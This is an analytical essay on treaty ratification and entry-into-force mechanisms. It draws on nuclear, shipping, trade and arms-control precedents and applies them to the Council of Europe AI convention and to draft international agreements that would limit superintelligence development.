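The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an informal body of governments that coordinate their exports of nuclear material and technology. They began meeting after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the group agreed to require full-scope safeguards. This meant that a state other than the five recognised nuclear powers could buy a reactor or its fuel only if it let international inspectors check all its nuclear material and facilities.

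States without nuclear weapons accept full safeguards inspections when they join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By making the same inspections a condition of nuclear exports, the Nuclear Suppliers Group in effect penalized India, Israel and Pakistan for staying outside the treaty, even though no treaty required the condition. None of the three joined. Argentina and Brazil accepted full safeguards in December 1991, shortly before the group adopted its rule, but they had also returned to civilian government and were ending their nuclear rivalry.

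The penalty hurt India, which had little good uranium. By 2008 its power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. But after losing most foreign help in the 1970s, India had learned to build reactors largely on its own, and it had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Giving up those weapons would have been a far greater loss than a shortage of electricity.

The United States, which had pressed hardest for strict conditions, then decided to lift them for India. President Bush wanted closer relations with India, partly as a counterweight to China, and reactor builders saw a large market. India offered to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, but not the others or its weapons, and repeated its voluntary moratorium on testing. In September 2008 the group's 45 members granted the exemption by consensus, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others had held out for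 stronger conditions.

Supporters argue that partial inspection was better than none, and that India had a good record of not passing its technology to others. On that view, the penalty did eventually lead to some inspection. But the result was poor for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India received much of what members get without having to join or sign the test ban treaty. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China built more reactors there, citing an agreement made before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

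Any one of the 45 governments could have blocked the exemption, so the penalty should have been very hard to remove. But the consensus rule did not protect small members from pressure by large ones. A penalty that a treaty requires might last longer, because members would have to amend the treaty or openly break it to lift the penalty. Even then, they are likely to look for a way to avoid the penalty when the outsider is a big customer and a useful ally.

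### Ships from non-parties

A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and might choose one that has not ratified a costly safety or pollution treaty. Shipping treaties deal with this through the rule of "no more favourable treatment". The 1973 convention on pollution from ships, for example, requires parties to apply its standards to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to deny those ships an advantage. Inspectors in a party's port can board such a ship and, if it falls short of the standards, detain it until the owner fixes the problem.

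The rule is consistent with the principle that a treaty creates no obligations for non-parties, because a state controls its own ports and a foreign ship that wants to use them accepts its conditions. Members also spend little on enforcement, since their inspectors already check ships and shipowners pay for repairs and delays.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, most penalties add a loss for staying out, while the shipping rule reduces what a state saves by free riding. In the earlier ten-state example, an outsider saved 3 and lost 0.5 for each member that penalized it, so the tipping point was six members. If port inspections forced outsiders to carry out half of the treaty, each outsider would save only 1.5, and the tipping point would fall to three members.

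The rule applies only once the treaty is in force, and shipping treaties often have thresholds weighted by tonnage. The 2004 convention on ballast water, which can carry invasive species between oceans, needed ratification by 30 states with a combined 35 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, and did not enter into force until September 2017. Such a clause gives great influence to a few countries with very large ship registers, such as Panama and Liberia.

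Port inspections also encourage compliance more than ratification. The United States has not ratified the ballast water convention or the 2006 convention on seafarers' working conditions, but American ships still have to meet those standards in many foreign ports. For the labour convention, the US Coast Guard issues statements of voluntary compliance that owners can show to inspectors. The Senate has therefore had little reason to act. This hardly matters if the aim is to change what companies do, but a treaty that requires a government to share information or admit inspectors would still need that government to ratify it.

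In fisheries, similar pressure did bring states into a treaty. *Using Trade Provisions* describes how members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna from ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fisheries and joined.

### When penalties work

The cases differ mainly in whether members controlled something, how badly outsiders needed it and what it cost members to withhold it.

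| Penalty and target | Members' control | Outsider's need | Cost to members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone trade bans, South Korea | Main export markets | High | Low | Joined |
| Ozone trade bans, China and India | Partial, as both could make CFCs | Moderate | Low | Joined once others agreed to pay |
| Nuclear supply condition, India | Nearly all reactor and fuel exports | High, but below the value of its weapons | Lost sales and a strained alliance | Members gave it up |
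| Port inspections, ships of non-parties | Most major ports | High | Low | Ships comply, but some states stay out |
| Hazardous waste trade ban, United States | Weak, as members can make separate agreements | Low | Low | Still outside |

The last row refers to the Basel Convention (1989), which bans trade in hazardous waste with non-parties but lets members trade with them under separate agreements. The United States trades waste with other rich countries under such an agreement, and this exception removed most of the pressure on it to join. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out, and the president has not ratified it.

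Members can also lose control of a good over time, because a country that expects to be cut off has a reason to make its own, as South Korea was doing with CFCs before it joined the Montreal Protocol. Chip export controls raise the same issue. A penalty works best if it starts before outsiders can replace what they would lose, which is an argument against the long delays before the trade bans in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Kigali Amendment take effect. But a short delay gives legislatures less time to approve the treaty, and states may refuse to sign if they expect to face the penalty themselves.

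The effect of trade measures also depends on who loses from them. South Korea's electronics exporters and the tuna fleets were organised and could appeal directly to their governments. The effects of India's fuel shortage were spread among electricity users, while its nuclear establishment had strong reasons to resist full inspection.

### Are such penalties legal?

Most countries belong to the WTO, whose main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), limits trade discrimination. Article I requires a member to treat every other member's products as well as it treats any country's. Article XI forbids most import and export bans. Suppose two WTO members are alike except that the first has ratified an environmental treaty and the second has not. A third member that buys a chemical from the first but bans imports of it from the second appears to break both rules,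 and the second never agreed to give up its trading rights.

The usual reply is that Article XX allows measures necessary to protect life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also restricts its own production or consumption. The measures must not be arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, or disguised protection for local industry. The ozone bans fit these conditions well. Members were cutting their own use of the chemicals, a large majority of states had endorsed the approach, and non-parties that met the same limits could keep trading. The last point is probably the strongest, because it means the bans depend on what a state does rather than on whether it has joined.

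No state had brought a trade dispute over the Montreal Protocol when the OECD study appeared in 1997. By then only 24 states, with a combined population of about 120 million, were outside the protocol, so few were left that might have brought one. The lack of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the protocol's trade bans were lawful. A treaty would be more open to challenge in its first years, when large economies might still be outside it.

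In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that a US ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles served a legitimate purpose but was applied unfairly, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States had made it more flexible and tried to negotiate more widely. Penalties that follow an open negotiation should therefore be easier to defend than a ban that one country imposes alone.

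The defence is weaker when the penalty is less closely related to the problem. A ban on trading CFCs plainly protects the ozone layer, whereas Nordhaus's tariff on everything that non-members export would also fall on goods that cause hardly any emissions. This is one reason Nordhaus assumed that governments would amend trade law first. Restrictions on nuclear exports are easier to defend legally because a separate exception for national security specifically mentions fissionable materials.

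Drafters still consider non-party trade clauses. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note on the proposed plastics treaty, presents them as a way to encourage ratification and prevent free riding. One precedent it cites, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, is milder than a ban because it lets members trade with a non-party that issues comparable permits. This lowers the legal risk, but it also lets a state keep its trade without asking its legislature to ratify the convention.

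## Deadlines set by domestic law or by an expiring treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention's entry-into-force date gave the US Senate a reason to vote in 1997, but senators could have let the date pass, because a treaty cannot control a legislature's committees or calendar. A domestic law, by contrast, can set a timetable for the vote or let an agreement proceed unless legislators object. An older treaty can also add pressure if it expires before its replacement is in force.

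### A timetable for trade agreements

Congress created a timetable for trade agreements in the Trade Act of 1974. The procedure was first called fast track and has officially been called trade promotion authority since 2002. Earlier trade agreements mostly cut tariffs, which Congress could authorise in advance. By the 1960s they also covered safety standards, government purchasing and other matters that often required new US laws. Other governments then had reason to fear that Congress would rewrite a finished deal or never vote on it.

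As Beth (2001), in *Trade Agreement Implementation*, explains, fast track takes away two of Congress's usual options, amending a bill and declining to act on it. Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2019) describes the main steps:

- The president submits the agreement with a bill to carry it out, and both houses introduce the bill automatically.
- The committees have 45 days in session to report the bill. If they don't, they lose control of it.
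- Any member can then move to take up the bill, and opponents cannot delay that motion by debating it.
- Each house debates the bill for at most 20 hours, cannot amend it and decides by simple majority.

Under these rules, Jesse Helms could not have held the Chemical Weapons Convention in committee, and Trent Lott could not have kept it off the floor. However, only days on which a house meets count towards the 45, so the process takes longer than 45 calendar days.

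In return, the president has to pursue negotiating objectives set by Congress and consult its members throughout the talks. The committees can also informally revise a draft of the bill before the president submits the final version. This "mock markup" is not binding, but presidents often follow it, so the committees can influence a text they cannot amend later.

Congress has used similar procedures outside trade. Beth counts some 30 policy areas with expedited procedures, including arms exports and the closing of military bases.

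### What happened to the agreements

Congress has approved 17 major trade agreements since 1979, all but one under trade promotion authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). The table shows some of them, along with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Congress never voted on.

| Agreement | Signed | Became US law | House vote | Senate vote |
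|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | December 1992 | December 1993 | 234–200 | 61–38 |
| Australia | May 2004 | August 2004 | 314–109 | 80–16 |
| Central America and Dominican Republic | May and August 2004 | August 2005 | 217–215 | 55–45 |
| Oman | January 2006 | September 2006 | 221–205 | 62–32 |
| Colombia | November 2006 | October 2011 | 262–167 | 66–33 |
| South Korea | June 2007 | October 2011 | 278–151 | 83–15 |
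| Trans-Pacific Partnership | February 2016 | Never | None | None |

NAFTA and the trade agreements with Central America and Oman needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Each received less than two thirds of the vote, so the same votes would have defeated them as treaties. Colombia's agreement received exactly two thirds.

None of the 17 agreements lost its final vote, but this doesn't show that members voted for them because of the timetable. The president has no deadline for submitting a signed agreement and can hold back one that looks likely to lose. President Obama never submitted a bill for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and the Trump administration abandoned the agreement in January 2017. As with treaty thresholds, the record of successes is partly due to someone judging beforehand what would pass.

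Presidents usually agree on the timing with congressional leaders. In April 2008 President George W. Bush instead sent Congress the Colombia agreement against the leaders' wishes. In *Pelosi Statement on House Removing Timetable*, Pelosi (2008) said she had advised him against it because Congress needed more time. Three days after Bush told her of his plan, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable for that one bill.

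The House could suspend the timetable because fast track operates as a rule of each house, and the Constitution lets each house change its own rules. A majority could have defeated the agreement just as it could suspend the timetable, but suspension spared members a vote on the agreement itself. Some members openly opposed the agreement, citing the murders of Colombian trade unionists, while others said only that they needed more time.

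Bush (2008), in *Statement on House of Representatives Action on Colombia Free Trade Agreement Legislation*, warned that the vote had damaged the trust needed to negotiate future trade agreements. That may have been an exaggeration, since both houses approved the agreements with Colombia, South Korea and Panama on a single day in October 2011. Fast-track authority for new agreements had lapsed in 2007, but agreements signed before then still qualified. The fast-track timetable guaranteed that a willing majority could vote, but it did not help create that majority in 2008.

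Trade promotion authority is temporary, so Congress also has to agree to the timetable first. The authority lapsed from 1994 to 2002, from 2007 to 2015, and again in July 2021. Congress had not renewed it by September 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) noted that presidents were making more trade deals without Congress's specific approval.

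### Letting silence count as approval

Fast track still requires a majority in each house to vote for the agreement, whereas the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 required no such vote. The act covered the deal that Iran reached that July with the United States and five other powers, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

The act gave Congress 60 days to review the deal, during which the president could not grant the new relief. According to Arms Control Today's *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*, Congress could pass a resolution of approval or disapproval, or do nothing. The deal would go ahead unless Congress disapproved.

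A resolution of disapproval was very hard to enact. In the 1980s the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could not cancel executive actions by a resolution that bypassed the president. Obama could therefore veto a resolution against his own deal, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015), even if Congress passed the resolution on the last day of the review, 17 September, he could still grant sanctions relief from 10 October unless both houses had overridden his veto.

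The resolution against the Iran nuclear deal never reached President Obama. Opponents of the deal needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Modarres (2015), in *Iran Digest*, reports that they got 58, with 42 senators against. Those 42 votes were enough to protect the deal, but a treaty would have needed 25 more for approval by a full Senate.

Britain has a similar rule for treaties. The government can ratify a treaty after 21 sitting days if Parliament has not objected. The governing party usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the timetable there, so opponents may struggle even to get a vote.

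| Procedure | If legislators do nothing | What opponents need to stop the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US treaty | It stays pending | 34 of 100 senators, or a committee chairman who won't act |
| Trade promotion authority | The committees lose control of the bill, and any member can call for a vote | A majority in either house |
| Iran review act | It goes ahead | Two thirds of both houses, if the president vetoes disapproval |
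| British treaty | The government can ratify it | A majority in the Commons, renewed if the government tries again |

Without the Iran review act, Obama could have waived the sanctions at once, because existing laws already let him do so and the deal was a political agreement that needed no ratification. The act gave Congress time and a chance to object, which helps explain why the Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1. Few senators would likely accept the same rule for a treaty that they could otherwise block by doing nothing.

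Approval by silence may also leave an agreement with little political support. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, which no senator had been required to vote for. But a Senate vote might not have prevented the withdrawal, since the United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

### New START and the missing inspections

When a treaty expires, its benefits end whether or not a legislature has approved a replacement. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 December 2009. Its inspections ended too, and the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that this loss gave both countries an interest in restoring inspections through a new treaty.

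Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, four months after the old treaty expired. The Senate consented on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty took effect in February 2011. Senators in 1997 had to weigh future losses, but supporters of ratification in 2010 could point to a current one, since American inspectors had been unable to visit Russian bases for a year.

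The lack of inspections made delay harmful but set no deadline for a vote. The Senate's calendar did more to determine the date. Republicans had gained seats in the November elections, and the new Senate would meet in January. If senators had not finished considering the treaty by then, it would have gone back to committee, as the Chemical Weapons Convention had in January 1997. The White House therefore had a strong reason to seek a vote in December, while Republicans who wanted concessions could threaten to wait.

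The administration made major concessions to win the votes it needed. It planned to spend more than $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against the treaty anyway. Obama also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defences. The Senate required him to seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover.

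New START was due to expire in February 2021, but its text allowed one extension of up to five years. Two days before the deadline, the United States and Russia agreed to extend it. The US Senate did not have to vote again because the negotiators had included the extension option in the treaty that the Senate approved a decade earlier.

The next expiry produced no agreement. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

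*New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States wanted a new treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal, that China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage, and that Russia said it would continue to observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. In November 2026 the leaders of all three countries promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

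In 2010 the Senate had a finished treaty that would restore what had been lost when the earlier one expired in 2009. In 2026 senators held a hearing two days before the expiry and introduced resolutions urging new talks, but they had no treaty to approve. An expiry date can put pressure on a legislature only if governments have negotiated something for it to vote on. Less was also lost in 2026 than in 2009, because there had been no inspections for years.

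### Treaties that nobody had to vote on

Senators faced no such loss from the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. President Coolidge sent it to the Senate in January 1926. Senators debated it that December, then returned it to committee without a vote. President Truman withdrew it in 1947, and President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970. The Senate consented in December 1974, almost 49 years after first receiving it.

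The 1925 Geneva Protocol took effect for each state as it ratified, so the Senate had no common starting date to meet. Nor did the protocol restrict trade with non-parties. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban bound them only towards other parties, so the United States formally lacked its protection against them. That seems to have had little influence in Washington, perhaps because the United States could threaten to retaliate in kind. In the 1970s the main dispute was whether the ban covered tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate consented after President Ford's administration agreed to renounce most such uses in war.

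The law of the sea convention has been before the Senate since 1994. The United States was at first a provisional member of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining under the high seas, but provisional membership ended on 16 November 1998 for states that had not ratified the convention. The Senate had not acted by then, and the United States has been only an observer since.

This is stronger evidence against dated triggers than the Geneva Protocol, because there was a real penalty with a known date. But commercial seabed mining was still far off, so hardly any American company lost money when the United States lost its seat. Helms also chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the convention. The committee approved it under other chairmen in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. By July 2012, 34 senators had said they would oppose it, enough to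 defeat it even if all 100 senators voted.

A fast-track procedure would have brought the convention to a floor vote years earlier, but the vote might have ended in rejection, as it did for the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Supporters sometimes have good reason to delay a vote they expect to lose.

### The case against forcing a vote

In the Colombia debate, the Democrat Louise Slaughter accused Bush of dictating Congress's schedule "according to his political calendar" (*Relating to the Consideration of H.R. 5724*, Congressional Record, 2008). Members who must vote by a fixed day on a text they cannot change lose much of their normal power to legislate, and this loss becomes more serious as trade agreements reach further into domestic law.

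David Dreier, a Republican, replied that Congress had accepted a bargain, and that members owed the administration a timely vote because it had consulted them 160 times before and during the negotiations. The timetable also has a democratic justification, since without one a single committee chairman can stop every other senator from deciding. The constitutional objection to fast track is fairly weak, because Congress wrote the rule and a majority of either house can set it aside. That also means fast track can overcome an obstructive chairman or a filibuster but not a hostile majority.

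A different objection concerns the two-thirds requirement. Molly Nixon argues that having to persuade so many senators keeps American commitments limited and meaningful. Defenders of fast track can answer that the Constitution gives both houses power over foreign commerce and tariffs, so a law is a proper way to approve a trade agreement. When opponents of NAFTA sued because it had not gone through the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question. The commerce argument would be harder to use for an agreement that mainly limited weapons.

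Approval by silence is more open to objection, because legislators may never take a position. In the Congressional Record, a senator complained during the Iran debate that a filibuster would deny the public "a real say". The act's defenders could reply that everyone had known the rules. A Democratic senator, also in the Congressional Record, quoted one of its authors as saying that they drafted it so that either approval or disapproval would need 60 votes. Other senators went further. Their proposed resolution, whose full title appears in LegiList's *SRES 251*, stated that the deal could override existing sanctions laws only if two thirds of the Senate consented or Congress passed new legislation.

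Legislative silence is easier to defend as consent in Britain, where the government can lose office if it loses the support of the Commons. An American president can stay in office even if both houses are opposed, so congressional silence is weaker evidence of agreement.

A legislature can also pass a law under which its own inaction constrains the executive. Nixon proposes that when an administration reports an international agreement late, the law should automatically restrict the money for carrying it out until Congress votes to release the funds.

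## The clauses in AI treaties signed or drafted so far

The first binding international treaty on AI needs only five ratifications to take effect, but more than two years after it opened for signature it had one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the treaty in May 2024 as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how capable AI models can become. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would set such limits, but even a draft with fifteen detailed articles has no article on entry into force.

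### Five ratifications

According to the legal site LexBlog, the convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. For example, if these conditions were met on 10 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The table shows the status as of late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's official record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

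| Signatories | Number | Ratified | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members | 15 | None | The five and the three |
| Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | None | The five only |
| European Union | 1 | 15 May 2026 | The five only |

None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, presumably because the EU acts for them here. The convention needs four more ratifications, and in practice at least three of them must therefore come from Council members outside the EU. Fifteen of these 19 states have signed. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino could meet the three-member requirement by themselves.

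Two years is not long for many treaties, though the landmine ban took effect within fifteen months of opening for signature, even with a requirement of forty ratifications. Counting each from the day it signed, the twenty states have had a combined 33 years or so to ratify the AI convention. If each state had a 5 per cent chance of ratifying in any given year, the chance that none had done so yet would be about 19 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance a year, it would be about 3 per cent. Ratification looks slow but not extraordinarily so, especially since few legislatures would finish their work in the first year.

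### Why the signatories have waited

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian financial site Portfolio. It is hard law in form because it is a treaty, not a recommendation or a code of ethics. For now, it mainly lets governments express support for regulating AI, because its institutions have not started work. Governments improve their reputations by signing, and the text is loose enough that signing does not force them to change their laws. Signing still obliges them not to defeat the convention's purpose.

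Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay: domestic approval takes time, and entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties. The Conference could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the convention and monitor how members applied it, and its views might gradually narrow what governments could do at home. Governments that treat AI as industrial policy and national security may not want that, particularly if their competitors have not accepted the same commitments.

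The signatures fit Jimoh's account. Eleven of the 21 signatories signed after the first day, the latest in June 2026, when only the EU had ratified. The convention requires little of its members, which fits less well with fear of the Conference. Under Article 3, reproduced on the legal site lagen.nu, members must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working for them. They must also address the risks from other private activity, but each member declares how it will do so. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main chapters to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

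According to Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, the United States and its non-European allies pushed for this choice, and the Americans might have left the negotiations without it. The convention also exempts AI used for national security. Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The exemptions helped win signatures, including the American one, but left legislatures with little to gain from ratifying. The environmental statistics suggest that vague treaties attract more ratifications, but a vague treaty gives states no reason to ratify quickly.

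The EU had an easier decision because it had already passed its AI Act. When it ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through that law. The US Senate was in a similar position when it approved the Kigali Amendment.

A country that stays out of the AI convention loses very little. Parties do not have to restrict trade with it, and Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes commentators who complained that the convention lacks enforcement mechanisms. A non-party would have no vote in the Conference of the Parties, but the Conference does not exist yet. Companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the AI Act whether or not their own country has ratified the convention, much as ships from non-parties must meet the standards of the ports they visit. No single legislature can block entry into force, because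 any three of the 15 Council members that have signed would meet the requirement for ratifications by members.

Javadi expects a United Nations treaty on AI to have more trouble attracting members. In the scenario Javadi finds most plausible, the UN adopts strict rules that cover companies and national security, and the United States, China and many European states stay out, as the nuclear powers did with the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. Javadi would still prefer a binding treaty with fewer members to a weak one. The Council of Europe's experience gives that preference some support, since weakening the text persuaded major powers to sign, but they have not yet ratified it.

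### The Shanghai agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. The organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

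The ministry's announcement describes the signatories as "becoming founding members" but does not give the conditions for entry into force or mention ratification. If states can join by signing alone, which would be unusual for a multilateral treaty, governments may not need parliamentary approval. If states also have to ratify, the prospect of helping to set up the organisation could encourage them to do so early, as the prospect of seats in the chemical weapons organisation did in 1997.

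TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. None of the founders named by TNW or the Chinese ministry has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Analysts described the organisation as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks, and the United States had set out a rival approach at a UN meeting the week before. Governments give up little by joining an organisation that promotes cooperation, so even rapid ratification would be little evidence of whether they would accept limits on their own AI.

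### A draft with deadlines but no starting date

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shows what a ban might look like. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure training. They would also put every AI chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into facilities open to inspectors.

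None of the draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification or entry into force, although several of its provisions depend on the day the treaty takes effect:

- Within 120 days, members must find all their large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them.
- Any further training of a model created before that day falls under a stricter limit of 10²³ operations.
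- Members hold their first review conference three years after that day.

If states adopted the text as it stands, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and any country at the talks could block the treaty by withholding its consent. The drafters probably did not intend this. They say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they expect governments to negotiate the whole text with expert help. But governments that borrowed the text in a hurry would still need to add an entry-into-force clause.

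The design of the treaty's institutions also does not determine which states must join. Five of the 15 seats on its executive council belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China. But a meeting needs only ten members, so the ten elected members could run the treaty without any of the five.

The draft is much more specific about non-parties. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Article I reserves ownership of potentially dangerous AI chips to members. That rule would not bind non-parties, so members would have to rely on export controls, sanctions or force. If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes as a last resort, whether or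 not the country is a member. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, a promise non-parties would not have made.

The chip ban has no grace period, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on Schedule 2 trade. A country that relied on members for its chips would feel the effect almost at once if it had not joined by the time the treaty took effect. But the ban would be weak if the main chip-producing countries stayed out, and the draft allows the treaty to start without them.

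Leaving the treaty would be harder than staying out. A member that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. This is meant to stop a country from building up its computing power as a member and then using it to race ahead. But a country that never joined would keep the chips it already had, unless others destroyed or seized them. A cautious legislature might therefore prefer to wait, since the country could join later but could not leave without losing its large chip clusters.

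### A version built around the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a longer version of the same plan. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence. This version also has fifteen articles, and none is devoted to ratification or entry into force.

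The agreement's executive council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing any training run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The agreement could hardly operate unless both had joined, so in practice it has a named-state threshold of two, although the text does not set one.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries did not enforce the limits elsewhere, they expect the next competitor to catch up in a couple of years. Starting with two members would therefore leave limited time to bring in the rest. They think the two countries could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by using economic sanctions where those offers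 were not enough.

A threshold of two would avoid the test ban treaty's problem of giving 44 states a veto. But the other members would have less control afterwards. The shorter draft lets any member block an amendment, while the longer one lets the executive council amend the agreement by consensus and members outside the council only make recommendations. A parliament in Britain or India would be approving both the present text and any changes the United States and China later agreed to make. US senators might object too, because the agreement does not require amendments to go back to national legislatures.

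Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Under such an arrangement, an entry-into-force clause that counted only states' ratifications would leave out Taiwan, even though its cooperation might matter more than that of most members.

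### Stages before and after the start

An appendix to the longer version describes six stages by which governments might reach and carry out the agreement. Scher and colleagues present these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration and then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems. In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The formal agreement comes only in the fourth stage, and the last two are about solving the problems of superintelligence and introducing it safely.

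The stages have no dates, and no number of ratifications triggers the next one, so they do not replace an entry-into-force clause. Governments could probably carry out much of the first two stages without asking their legislatures to approve a new treaty, which would make it easier to start early. Legislators would then have some evidence of whether the other side kept its word by the time they received the formal agreement.

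Another appendix gives a timetable for finding AI chips once the agreement is in force. The deadlines are roughly based on how quickly a cluster could complete a prohibited training run.

| Size of cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time needed for 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
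| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable does not quite match the agreement, which gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. It also depends on governments already tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips, training staff and preparing secure facilities before the first day. This would require money and perhaps new legal powers, so some legislatures would have to act well before the treaty bound anyone. A waiting period between the last necessary ratification and entry into force would help, as would provisional application of the rules on reporting chips.

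Delay would also weaken the limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued and the agreement took two years to enter into force, the limit would by then allow models that would have needed about nine times as much computing when states signed. The agreement's technical staff could propose changes to the limit, and make urgent ones immediately, but only once the agreement was in force.

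A fixed starting date could also give companies a reason to finish their largest training runs before it. The limit of 10²⁴ operations would not apply to models they had already trained, although they could not train those models much further. The customary duty not to defeat a signed treaty's purpose might restrain governments, but it is vague when applied to a company's training schedule.

### Other proposals

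*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Public AI safety institutes would test models above a computing threshold, and governments would pause the development of any model that an institute judged unacceptably risky. The treaty would work only if the United States and China joined, but the proposal has no rule for when the treaty would enter into force.

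The treaty is conditional because the pause depends on what the tests find. A legislature could approve it without agreeing to stop any particular project, which might make it easier to ratify than an immediate ban. The legislature would still have to accept the cost of audits and reporting straight away, and trust other countries' institutes to make honest decisions about their own companies. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that governments may not agree to such a treaty until the public takes the risks more seriously, possibly after AI has caused concrete harm.

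Their list of provisions contains no penalty for non-parties, although they regard trade and the sharing of AI's benefits as the most promising incentives. They also review earlier proposals, including a 2023 scheme by Robert Trager and others. Under this scheme, an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This penalty would depend on a country's safety rules, which could make it easier to defend under trade law, as with the Montreal Protocol's exception for non-parties that met its limits.

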